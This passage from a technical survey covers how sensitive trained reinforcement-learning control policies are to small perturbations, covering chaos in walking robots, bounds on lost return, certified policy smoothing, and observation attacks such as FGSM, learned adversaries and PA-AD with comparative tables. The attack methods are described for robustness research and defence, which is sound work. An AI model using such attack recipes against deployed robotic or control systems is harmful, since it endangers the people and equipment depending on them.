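In 2022, Ramesh and Ravindran found a similar divide on simulated robots without friction or ground contact. The exponent was negative for trained policies on Reacher, Pendulum and Cartpole, and positive on four harder tasks with several linked poles. Foot strikes therefore can't be the only source of sensitivity. Ramesh and Ravindran measured only until the robot reached its goal, so the positive exponents apply to the swing-up, not the balancing afterward.

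An average exponent can hide differences between starting states. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies finite-time exponents to a DDPG policy and argues that, unlike an average return, they can show where in space the reward declines.

#### A walker tilted by 0.0005 degrees

In one demonstration, Young and Pugeault let a SAC policy control the walker from starting positions that differed only in the torso's angle, which they changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. Neither the policy nor the simulator had any randomness. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied significantly.

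Young and Pugeault then varied the size of a single initial perturbation while keeping its direction fixed. The total reward swung up and down between nearby sizes instead of falling steadily as the perturbation grew, so a larger perturbation could do less harm than a smaller one. Some runs did badly although the policy did well on average. Young and Pugeault show the spread in reward in charts but give no summary figure for it.

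The Lyapunov exponent for the sequence of rewards was positive in the walker and cheetah tasks and negative in the simpler ones. Dreamer V3's rewards therefore converged in the simpler tasks even though its movements did not.

### A single push and constant noise

These experiments disturb the robot's true state once, at the start. Most attacks instead alter every observation, which affects the state only through the policy's actions. Once an attack has changed the state, the difference spreads as it does in these experiments.

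Suppose each false reading shifts the next state by 0.0001, always in the fastest-growing direction, and λ = 0.1. A single shift takes 92 steps to grow to 1. If the attack continues at every step, the total difference after n steps is

0.0001 × (1 + e^0.1 + e^0.2 + … + e^(0.1(n−1)))

which reaches 1 after about 70 steps. Repeating the attack therefore saves only about 22 steps, because the earliest shift has had the longest time to grow and contributes the most.

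Constant noise has a bigger advantage if the adversary can see how the robot responds and adjust the next perturbation. Young and Pugeault suggest that an attacker could keep steering the robot towards the trajectories with the lowest reward, but they did not build such an attack. In their conference slides, they add that a single attack can significantly reduce performance. Their charts support this for an attacker who can try many perturbations in an exact copy of the simulator. Against a physical robot, chaos would also limit the attacker, because predicting the long-term effect of a single push would require knowing the robot's state extremely precisely.

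### Fractal returns

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out how this divergence affects the discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a number just below 1. After a disturbance, trajectories separate at the rate λ, while discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards at the rate −ln γ.

If λ < −ln γ, discounting wins. A small change to the initial state then changes the return by at most a fixed multiple of its size. If λ > −ln γ, the guarantee is weaker:

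|change in return| ≤ C × d^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

where d is the size of the initial change and C is a constant. The number α is the Hölder exponent. When α is below 1, a graph of the return can be fractal, with jagged detail at every scale and no well-defined slope.

Young and Pugeault discuss this work in terms of changes to the policy's parameters (its network weights), but the original paper also proves the result for changes to the initial state. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) restates the result and includes a third case, a change to a single action.

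With the common choice γ = 0.99, −ln γ is about 0.01, so a policy with λ = 0.1 has α ≈ 0.1. Making the perturbation 1,000 times smaller then only halves the bound on the change in return, since 1,000^0.1 ≈ 2. This is because the smaller perturbation delays the divergence by 69 steps, as calculated earlier, and 0.99^69 is about one half.

Wang and colleagues show with a simple example that no tighter bound holds in general. A point moves along a line from −1 to 1. Each step multiplies its position by θ, stopping at the ends of the line, and adds a penalty equal to its distance from zero. A point that starts at exactly zero never moves, so its total penalty is 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and θ = e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, a starting error of 0.0001 leads to a total penalty of at least 39 out of a possible 100, and an error of 0.0000001 still leads to at least 19.

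The discounted return in this example is continuous, so it has a tolerance threshold. If the bound C × d^α allows a loss of 100% at d = 1, guaranteeing a loss below 5% requires d to be at most about 10⁻¹³, which is too small to help in choosing a sensor.

#### How far the theorem applies

The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the return can change, but the actual change can be smaller. For example, if every state has the same cost, the return never changes, even if the motion is chaotic.

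It also concerns infinite episodes, whereas experimenters usually add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Wang and colleagues note that the return is smooth when the episode is finite and the physics is differentiable, but a smooth return can still be very steep. With λ = 0.1, a tiny difference could in principle grow by a factor of e^100 over 1,000 steps, so a graph of the return would look jagged at any perturbation size anyone could test.

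Their experiments changed the parameters of randomly generated policies, not the starting states of trained ones. They estimated a Hölder exponent of about 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaos. On Hopper, the curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8, began to look jagged at 0.9 and had no visible slope at 0.99. An inverted pendulum, their non-chaotic comparison, gave a smooth curve. The walker experiment by Young and Pugeault is more direct evidence about trained policies under state perturbations.

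The two kinds of sensitivity may still be connected. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* argues that if changes to a policy's parameters barely affect its reward, changes to its actions will also have little effect on it, and reports simulations that support this.

### Training policies to be less chaotic

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. The world model predicts three futures from the same starting point, and the penalty grows as they spread apart.

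The table gives λ before and after this change, called Lyapunov regularisation. The last two columns show how long a difference of 0.0001 would take to reach 1, estimated from λ.

| Task | λ, ordinary | λ, regularised | Steps, ordinary | Steps, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 283 | Never |
| Cartpole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 370 | 399 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 618 | 392 |
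| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 55 | 141 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 57 | 66 |
| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 68 | 83 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 273 | 325 |

Only the point-mass task became stable. On the walking task, λ fell by 13%, which delays the divergence by about nine steps. On the swing-up task, λ rose. Returns without noise stayed broadly similar, rising 11% on the swing-up task and falling 8% on the cheetah task.

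The effect may be modest partly because Dreamer predicts only 15 steps ahead. At λ = 0.16, a difference grows about elevenfold in that time, so a very small one is still very small when the prediction ends. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the penalty also depends on how well the world model predicts divergence.

They then added Gaussian noise to every observation, with standard deviations from 0 to 1. The regularised policies did significantly better than ordinary Dreamer V3 on four of the six tasks, and about the same on walker stand and cheetah run. These gains don't match the changes in λ. Walker stand had the largest fall in λ but no clear gain, while swing-up improved despite a higher λ. Noise that large may take the robot well outside the range where λ applies, or the penalty may help in some other way. Because the noise was random, the test doesn't show how the policies would cope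 with an adversarial attack.

#### The 2026 follow-up

Young and Pugeault (2026) took a different approach in *GIFT*, which works on policies trained with any algorithm. They argue that chaos arises partly because the reward leaves some movements unconstrained. For example, the reward for teaching a simulated humanoid to walk depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso but not on the exact position of its limbs.

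*GIFT* therefore trains a policy in two stages. The policy first learns the task as usual. The experimenters run it from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then replace the task's reward with one that is close to 1 when the robot's next observation is close to the next point on the reference run, and continue training. The new reward covers every observed variable, so the policy learns to correct deviations that did not affect the original reward.

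| Task | SAC | SAC with *GIFT* | PPO | PPO with *GIFT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

For SAC, the extra training reduced λ by a factor of 8 to 56. On humanoid walk, a difference of 0.0001 would have grown to 1 in 48 steps before the extra training, but would grow to only about 0.003 in 1,000 steps after it. Five of SAC's six exponents are now below 0.01, so with γ = 0.99 the fractal result would no longer apply to those policies. The average return changed little, rising from 920 to 940 on humanoid walk and falling from 759 to 735 on walker run.

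Young and Pugeault say that *GIFT* reduces λ about tenfold for both algorithms, but their figures support this only for SAC. For PPO, the largest reduction was about threefold, and λ did not improve on walker walk. PPO also never learned the humanoid tasks, where its average returns were 84 or less out of 1,000, so its low λ values there probably come from robots that had fallen over.

Exponents slightly above zero may be about as good as a walking robot can achieve. If the robot starts a centimetre further forward, nothing in the task corrects the difference, so it lasts for the whole episode without growing. This forward shift alone gives an exponent of zero, even for a perfectly steady walk.

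*GIFT* cautions that a policy may not return to the reference run from a very different starting state, and that the run with the highest reward may be hard to stabilise. It measures λ and returns but does not test repeated noise on the observations. *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, describes the earlier penalty as an adjustable trade-off between performance and predictability.

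### When disturbances die out

In a stable system, a single small disturbance has only a temporary effect. With λ = −0.05, the gap between two trajectories shrinks tenfold about every 46 steps. Noise at every step keeps adding new differences, but the old ones fade. If each false reading shifts the state by 0.0001 and λ = −0.1, the gap levels off at about 0.001. Halving the noise halves that level, whereas in a chaotic system it would only delay the divergence.

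In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to have this kind of stability. They trained a second network to define a distance between states, and penalised the policy whenever that distance failed to shrink fast enough. If it shrinks fast enough everywhere, all nearby trajectories converge exponentially, and limited disturbances cause only limited errors. In a handstand test, their robot stayed inside a marked circle, while robots trained with ordinary PPO or either of two other methods left it. The theory assumes smooth physics, which is an idealisation for feet that strike the ground.

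Policies with a memory can also recover. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports experiments on maze navigation and Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. After a disturbance to the policy's memory alone, the memory returned to the same repeating cycle as before, though this took longer in some Procgen games. The result doesn't cover disturbances to the game itself.

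*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a policy trained to copy an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the system is stable on its own and under the expert's control. One therefore has to measure λ while the trained network controls the system.

A negative λ describes only the effect of very small disturbances. A robot that recovers from every slight nudge can still fall after a hard push. The largest disturbance from which it always recovers is a real threshold for the trajectory, although smaller disturbances can still change individual actions. Under constant noise, the robot's movements stay close to the noise-free ones as long as the accumulated error remains within that recoverable range. The threshold can't be determined from λ, so finding it requires tests with disturbances of increasing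 size.

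## Why average return can stay flat while actions change

Almost any noise changes a walking robot's torques at least slightly, and in a chaotic task its trajectory soon changes too, but the average return may barely change. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on Walker2D. One of them, maximal action difference, doesn't use the reward and is designed to push the torques as far from their noise-free values as the perturbation budget allows. At a budget of 0.05, it lowered the ordinary policy's average return by only 3%, while an attack designed to find harmful torques lowered it by 80%.

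### Small errors near the best action

Suppose a robot chooses one torque a at each step and receives

reward = 1 − (a − a*)²

where a* is the best torque. The policy has learned to choose a* exactly, and its torque shifts by 5 for each unit of noise in its reading. This rate is the policy's slope. Noise of size ε then moves the torque by up to 5ε and costs up to (5ε)² = 25ε².

At ε = 0.01, the torque is off by 0.05, which lowers the reward by 0.0025, or 0.25%. At ε = 0.1, it is off by 0.5, which lowers the reward by 25%. The loss grows with the square of ε, so the return curve looks flat near ε = 0 even though the actions change.

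An experiment that can only detect losses of 2% or more will first show an effect at ε = √(0.02/25), or about 0.028. With a detection limit of 0.5%, the effect first shows at about 0.014. The apparent threshold for the same policy therefore depends on the experiment's sensitivity, and nothing in the policy or the task changes at either value.

Near any smooth peak in the reward, a small change in action reduces the reward very little. The slope is zero at the peak, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the change. The peak has to lie inside the range of allowed actions, because the slope may not be zero at the edge.

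#### From one step to an episode

An action also affects later rewards, so the peak that matters is in the Q-value, the expected return after taking the action. Andam and colleagues build on an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. For a deterministic policy, it amounts to

loss in return = expected sum of [Q(s, clean action) − Q(s, executed action)]

where the sum runs over the states s of the attacked episode, with later steps discounted as usual. The clean action is the one the policy would choose in s without noise. Both Q-values assume that the policy acts undisturbed from the next step on.

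The identity holds exactly however far the attacked trajectory has moved from the clean one, so chaos doesn't have to lower the return. A robot can end up in a completely different place and still take nearly the best action there. In the example, losing 0.0025 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 2.5 points out of 1,000, which is still 0.25%.

In a chaotic system, though, a tiny change in torque can lead to a very different future, so the Q-value may drop steeply on either side of the best action. The loss then grows with the square of the error only for noise too small to matter in practice.

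### Policies that are not optimal

If the policy's torque is 0.2 too high, its clean reward is 0.96. Noise of 0.01 can move the torque by 0.05 in either direction. Moving it closer to a* raises the reward by 0.0175, while moving it further away lowers the reward by 0.0225, nine times the drop the same noise causes for the optimal policy.

An adversary chooses the harmful direction, so halving a small perturbation only about halves the damage. Random noise that pushes equally often in both directions lowers the return by 0.0025 on average, the same as for the optimal policy, because the gains cancel most of the losses. As perturbations grow, a policy's return can therefore stay flat under random noise but fall steeply under attack.

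Noise raises the average return if it pushes a suboptimal policy toward better actions more often than worse ones, or if it interrupts a mistake the policy keeps repeating. This may explain the gains on Ant in the 2024 experiment and PPO's gains on LunarLander.

Zhang and colleagues recorded another case on Humanoid, where an ordinary PPO policy averaged 5,271 over 50 episodes without noise, 5,648 under random noise and 5,495 under a weak attack. The strongest attack, with the same budget of 0.075, cut its return to 884. A robustly trained policy reached 6,624 without noise after the same number of training steps, so the ordinary policy had plenty of room to improve.

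The standard deviation of the returns was 1,074 without noise and 87 with random noise, probably because a few of the episodes without noise ended in early falls and none of the noisy ones did. With so few falls, that difference could be partly luck, so the result is weak evidence that noise helped the robot walk.

### The edge of the action range

The best torque is sometimes the largest one allowed. Suppose the reward equals the torque, up to a limit of 1. If the network outputs exactly 1, noise of 0.01 can lower the torque by 0.05 and the reward by 5%. This loss is twenty times the loss at a smooth peak, and it grows in proportion to the noise.

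With clipping, a network that outputs 1.4 loses no reward until ε reaches 0.08, after which the reward falls linearly. The return curve therefore has a sharp threshold, whose position depends on how far the network's output exceeds the clipping limit.

### Tasks that end with a fall

A walking robot that wobbles a little more than usual still earns nearly its full reward, but one that wobbles enough to fall earns nothing for the remaining steps. As the perturbation budget grows, the return from a single episode can therefore decline gently and then drop abruptly. Episodes with different starting poses drop at different budgets, so their average return declines more gradually.

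A nearly flat average may also hide a few falls. In the Walker2D test, the maximal action difference attack lowered the average return by only 3% but raised its standard deviation from 38 to 716. If two of 50 episodes each lost about 3,760 points to a fall and the other 48 lost nothing, the average would drop by the same amount and the standard deviation would be about 740.

Andam and colleagues tested policies trained with RADIAL on one task that never ends early and two that end if the agent falls. The table shows the lowest return under three families of learned attack. Each return is the mean of the middle half of the episodes, ranked by return.

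| Task | Budget | Ends with a fall? | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | No | 4,054 | 4,028 | 0.6% |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Yes | 3,487 | 859 | 75% |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | Yes | 3,114 | 543 | 83% |

Falls probably account for much of the difference, but return can also drop sharply on a task without them. On HalfCheetah, the return of a policy trained with WocaR-RL, another robust training method, fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack. The RADIAL policy's return on HalfCheetah may have stayed flat because its torques responded very little to the readings. In the formula 25ε², the 25 is the square of the policy's slope, so a policy with a slope of 1 would lose only ε². The flat return doesn't show that the RADIAL policy was near a peak, since another policy in the same study reached 5,903 without an attack.

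### Do the least important moves flip first?

Noise either leaves a DQN's action unchanged or switches it to another one. A switch lowers expected return by the difference between the two actions' true Q-values. The amount of noise needed to cause a switch depends partly on the difference between the network's estimates of those Q-values. If the estimates are accurate and about equally sensitive to noise in every state, then as noise increases, the first actions to switch are those where switching reduces expected return the least.

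Suppose the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, and noise of size ε can overcome a lead of up to 10ε. At ε = 0.01, the adversary can flip the 10% of decisions with leads below 0.1. Each flip loses 0.05 points on average, so the average loss across all decisions is 0.005 points. At ε = 0.001, the adversary can flip 1% of decisions, each losing 0.005 points on average, so the average loss across all decisions is 0.00005 points. Reducing the noise tenfold reduces the loss a hundredfold, because the adversary can flip a tenth as many decisions and each flip loses a tenth as much.

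Pong seems to fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues found that the agent's moves are easiest to change when the paddle has little to do. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that moves matter most when the ball is close to the paddle and approaching it.

The pattern may not hold elsewhere. The network's estimate of which decisions matter may be wrong, or noise in an important state may shift its outputs so much that even an action with a large lead loses it. Action changes that each barely reduce the return can also add up. For example, a car heading for a tree can pass it on either side, so switching once from left to right makes little difference. But an adversary that keeps switching the choice can hold the car in the middle until it crashes.

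For average return to stay flat, the noise must also be too small to make one state look like another that needs a different action. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state task in which the adversary can disguise each state as another. The policy that is best without noise then earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected.

An adversary with a limited total perturbation budget can avoid using it on decisions where changing the action would barely reduce the return. The attack that Kumar and colleagues built for DQNs changes an observation only if it can force an action whose estimated Q-value is lower than the original action's by at least a set amount.

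#### Searching every possible episode

Wu and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum return for one starting state of a deterministic game. Their search starts with the episode without noise and gradually raises the perturbation budget. Each time the budget exceeds a certified radius, the search adds a branch for the move the adversary might force and follows it to the end. The guaranteed minimum is the lowest return among all the branches.

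If the first few action changes do not lower the return, the guaranteed minimum return stays at the clean return despite them. The certified tolerance threshold is then higher than the exact threshold, even with a margin of zero. Over a wide range of perturbation budgets, the return under a PGD attack equalled the guaranteed minimum, so the worst-case return at those budgets is known exactly.

The number of branches can grow exponentially with episode length. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps of the Atari games but only 10 steps of CartPole and Highway. They could guarantee a nonzero score on Pong only for small perturbations.

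### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't require the policy to be near a peak. It limits the loss in discounted return from any starting state:

loss ≤ α × (largest total variation distance)

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|

The largest distance is the maximum over all states and allowed perturbations, γ is the discount factor, and max|R| is the size of the largest one-step reward or penalty.

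In September 2026, Andam and colleagues pointed out that the proof had left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the first term. The corrected constant is

α = 2 × max|R| / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this is 20,000 instead of 19,802, so the correction hardly changes the result. Andam and colleagues make a more important change by replacing the largest distance with the average over the states that the clean policy visits. For a DQN, a single vulnerable state anywhere raises the largest distance to 1 and makes the original bound useless. The average is the share of visited states in which the adversary changes the action, weighted toward earlier states.

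Even the improved bound is weak. With these rewards, the discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200 points. The bound reaches 200 when the average total variation distance is 0.01, and above that it adds no information. It guarantees a loss of at most 5 points only if the average distance is at most 0.00025, or one changed move in 4,000.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many chances the adversary has to cause a mistake, and the other reflects how long the consequences can last. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 point per step until the first wrong move and −1 per step after that. If the adversary can force a wrong move with probability 0.0001 at each step, the expected loss is 1.98 points. The bound is 2 points, so the bound can't be much lower for tasks in which one mistake makes all later rewards negative.

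In most tasks, the loss is smaller than this limit. Andam and colleagues derive another limit from the policy's advantages, which measure how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average choice. If every advantage is between -0.1 and 0.1, the loss is at most about 2,000 times the average distance, a tenth of the previous limit.

#### From action probabilities to noise

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, convert the bound into a limit that depends directly on the budget:

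loss ≤ α × c × L × ε

Here L is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and c converts a change in output into a total variation distance. Pedley and colleagues prove that pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, can't increase their estimate of L, so the guarantee on the loss can't get worse, although the clean return might.

For a policy that draws a torque from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, c is about 2. If L is 5, the corrected α limits the loss to about 200,000ε points. This limit reaches the maximum possible loss of 200 points at ε = 0.001, and it guarantees a loss of at most 5 points only up to ε = 0.000025. Pedley and colleagues use the 2020 constant, which is 1% smaller here.

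This limit is a straight line that rises from zero, so it doesn't establish a flat region. It doesn't rule one out either, because the actual loss can be anywhere below the line. A loss that grows with the square of the noise is consistent with the limit.

### A certificate for the return

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, guarantees a return without guaranteeing any individual action. The policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the result. It needs only one noisy copy of the observation per step, so it runs almost as fast as the original policy, and it also works with continuous actions.

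Suppose the smoothed policy reaches a chosen return with probability at least p when there is no adversary. Under attack, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. B is the adversary's l2 budget for the whole episode, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The adversary can divide it between steps in any way.

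With p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B = σ, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74.

| B | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.1σ | 0.939 |
| 0.5σ | 0.874 |
| σ | 0.74 |
| 2σ | 0.36 |

The guarantee starts to fall as soon as B exceeds zero, but when p is very high, it falls so slowly at first that it would look flat on a chart. If a policy wins all of 10,000 test games, its p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and its guarantee at B = σ is still about 0.99.

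If an adversary adds noise of l2 length ε at each of H steps, the noise over all H steps has l2 length B = ε√H. When B = σ in a 1,000-step episode, the noise at each step is only about σ/32 long.

#### Why the guarantee has no flat start

When smoothing protects a single decision, a perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs without changing its shape. Over an episode, the adversary can see how the policy reacts to one noisy observation before choosing the next perturbation, so the joint distribution changes shape. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptation can't push the probability below the formula's lower bound.

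They also show that the limit is the best possible. In a one-step game that the policy wins if its noisy reading is below a cut-off, let p be the probability of winning without an attack. An adversary that uses its whole budget B to raise the reading lowers this probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). Therefore, no guarantee based only on p and σ can stay at p when B is above zero, although a particular policy may do better than its guarantee.

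Tests suggest that some policies keep about the same average return even when an attack changes their actions. Smoothed policies lost much less return under attack than their certificate, a guaranteed minimum average return, allowed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. In CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed policies' guaranteed average return was higher than the return of undefended policies under attack.

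The certificate became useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The certificate has to allow for a perturbation that ruins all later rewards, even though one lost rally in Pong has little effect on the next. The perturbation budget needed to disrupt every rally grows with the square root of the number of rallies, but the amount of smoothing noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

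### Choosing a margin

Each of these results gives a positive threshold once an acceptable loss is chosen. The table shows this threshold for the smooth-peak example, the corrected return-loss bound and policy smoothing with p = 0.95. The column for the bound assumes γ = 0.99, rewards within ±1 and a clean discounted return of 100. For policy smoothing, the accepted loss is in percentage points of the probability.

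| Accepted loss | Smooth peak, largest ε | Return-loss bound, largest average total variation | Policy smoothing, largest B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.00025 | 0.36σ |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.00005 | 0.09σ |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.000005 | 0.01σ |

All three thresholds shrink towards zero as the accepted loss does. The theory therefore supports a tolerance threshold for a stated margin, but generally not a sharp threshold below which noise causes no loss. A sharp threshold requires some special feature of the policy or the task, such as discrete actions where the preferred one scores clearly above the others, or torques that the program clips.

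## How attack strength moves the apparent threshold

The return under an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so an attack can show that a tolerance threshold lies below some budget, but not that the threshold lies above it.

Suppose a policy has a clean return of 4,000 and the accepted loss is 10%, so the return can fall to 3,600. If an attack at ε = 0.05 lowers the return to 3,000, the threshold is below 0.05. If the attack lowers it only to 3,900, the threshold could still be below 0.05, because a stronger attack at the same ε might push the return under 3,600.

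### When a measured curve rises

The worst-case return can't rise as the perturbation budget grows, so any rise in a measured curve must come from a weak attack or noisy averages.

Experimenters can correct a curve of return against budget by replacing each point with the lowest return they found at that budget or any smaller one. With the Visual Foresight defence, for example, the average Pong score was 0.7 at a budget of 0.01 but 7.6 at 0.05. Any perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.05, so the worst-case score at 0.05 is at most 0.7, apart from sampling error.

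Every perturbation budget allows the adversary to do nothing, so the worst-case return can't exceed the clean return. An attack that raises the return has failed, though it may still show something about the policy.

When many attacks are tested, the lowest average return overstates the damage, because it is low partly by chance. Running that attack again on new episodes removes this bias.

### Random noise and aimed noise

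Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared random noise with FGSM on an A3C policy for Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced the score. FGSM was effective at ε = 0.001, so it needed perturbations at least twenty times smaller than random noise did. They describe this advantage as an order of magnitude in their introduction and as "orders of magnitude" in their results section.

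Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard explained why image classifiers tolerate larger random perturbations than adversarial ones in *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise* (2016). Suppose the chosen action's lead over the next-best action changes at the same rate g for each of d inputs. FGSM moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, so the lead falls by dεg. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the lead typically changes by √d × εg. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large to change the lead by the same amount.

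The value of √d is 168 for an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs and about 4 for Walker2D, which has 17. A random-noise test can therefore overstate the threshold of an image-based policy a hundredfold, while the error may be modest for a robot with few sensors. This assumes that the network is nearly linear over the distance involved. The overstatement is also smaller if only a few inputs matter.

The policy in the 2017 experiment received 42 × 42 pixels, which gives a ratio of 42. The comparison isn't a clean test of the formula because the random noise only brightened pixels, so part of it shifted every frame in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

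An attacker can also choose when to attack. Kos and Song timed attacks using the policy's value estimate, which is high when the policy is likely to score soon. Attacking only when this estimate exceeded a cut-off was very effective and altered 120 frames per episode on average. Attacking every tenth frame altered about 125 and was much less effective. A test with evenly spaced attacks can therefore make a policy look tolerant when the same number of well-timed attacks would defeat it.

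### Attacks that choose one step at a time

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues uses KL divergence to measure the change in the policy's actions. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean observation, so the search has to start from a randomly shifted observation.

Robust Sarsa, from the same 2020 study, also estimates how harmful the new torques would be. PPO has no Q-function, so the attacker trains one by watching the policy act. After each step, the attacker moves the estimate for the current state and action towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. An extra training term keeps the estimates from changing abruptly when the action changes slightly, which makes their gradients more useful. The attacker then searches for the permitted observation that leads the policy to the torques with the lowest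 estimated value.

Both attacks treat each step separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that this can miss the worst case. Their counterexample for attacks that suppress the best action has two consecutive decisions. The following version uses invented numbers.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a road and a bridge. The road earns 8 points. At the bridge, the robot chooses again between crossing slowly, which earns 10 points, and crossing fast, which earns nothing. The policy takes the bridge half the time and then crosses slowly 90% of the time, so the bridge earns 9 points on average and the expected return without an attack is 8.5. The adversary can shift any of these probabilities by up to 0.5.

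- A greedy adversary suppresses the best action at the fork, which is the bridge. The robot always takes the road and earns 8 points.
- An adversary that plans ahead sends the robot onto the bridge every time, then cuts the chance of a slow crossing from 90% to 40%. The robot earns 4 points on average.

The greedy attack reduces the return by 6% and the planned one by 53%. If a 10% loss is acceptable, a tester who used only the greedy attack would wrongly conclude that this budget is within the tolerance threshold.

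An attack guided by the policy's Q-values also sends the robot down the road, because those values don't account for interference on the bridge. MAD rates both directions at the fork equally, since both change the probabilities by the same amount.

### Learning the attack

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* treats the attack as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can regard the policy and the physics together as one environment. Each step then runs as follows:

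1. The adversary, itself a neural network, receives the true state and outputs a change for each reading.
2. A program cuts each change down to the budget and adds it to the observation.
3. The victim acts on the false observation, and the simulator computes its reward and the next state.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward.

An adversary that maximises its own total reward minimises the victim's, so the optimal adversary is the worst case for the victim. The attacker can train an adversary with PPO or another standard algorithm, without access to the victim's network. However, training may not find the optimal adversary, and only that one is guaranteed to be the worst case.

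The same study applies the idea to a small grid world, where the victim's policy is an exact table of moves instead of a neural network. The adversary may shift the victim's apparent position by only one cell, but that is enough to lead the victim into a trap repeatedly. Some policies are therefore fragile in ways that a smoother network wouldn't fix.

#### A director and an actor

The learned adversary has to choose 17 numbers at every step in Walker2D, 111 in Ant, and 28,224 in an Atari game. Sun and colleagues make the problem smaller with a two-part attack called PA-AD. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, selects an action for the victim to take. An actor then uses the victim's gradients to find the permitted observation that brings the victim closest to that action. The actor solves for this observation directly and needs no training.

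For Ant, the director chooses 8 torques instead of 111 changes to the readings. For an Atari game, it chooses one of at most 18 moves. If the victim is deterministic, this simplification loses nothing in principle, because two observations that lead to the same action have the same effect on the environment.

For a stochastic victim, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that some worst-case adversary always pushes the probabilities as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction, so the director doesn't have to choose a distance. Their program only approximates this adversary, because the actor usually takes a single FGSM step and the director may learn a poor strategy.

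The method works well if the actor can force most moves. In one test on a DQN for Pong, a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.005 forced the randomly chosen move every time. Against an image classifier with a similar network, the same attack forced the chosen label only 15% of the time. Budgets that are safe for classifiers are therefore a poor guide to which budgets are safe for policies.

### The same policy at the same budget

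*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* and Sun and colleagues attacked the same trained policies at the same l-infinity budgets. The table combines their results, each averaged over 50 episodes. For the last three attacks, the experimenters trained adversaries with many settings and reported the lowest return.

SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues, penalises changes in the policy's output under small perturbations. ATLA-PPO alternates between training the policy and training an adversary. The version in the table also has a memory and uses a penalty similar to SA-PPO's.

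| Robot and budget | Policy | Clean | Random | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2D, 0.05 | Ordinary PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
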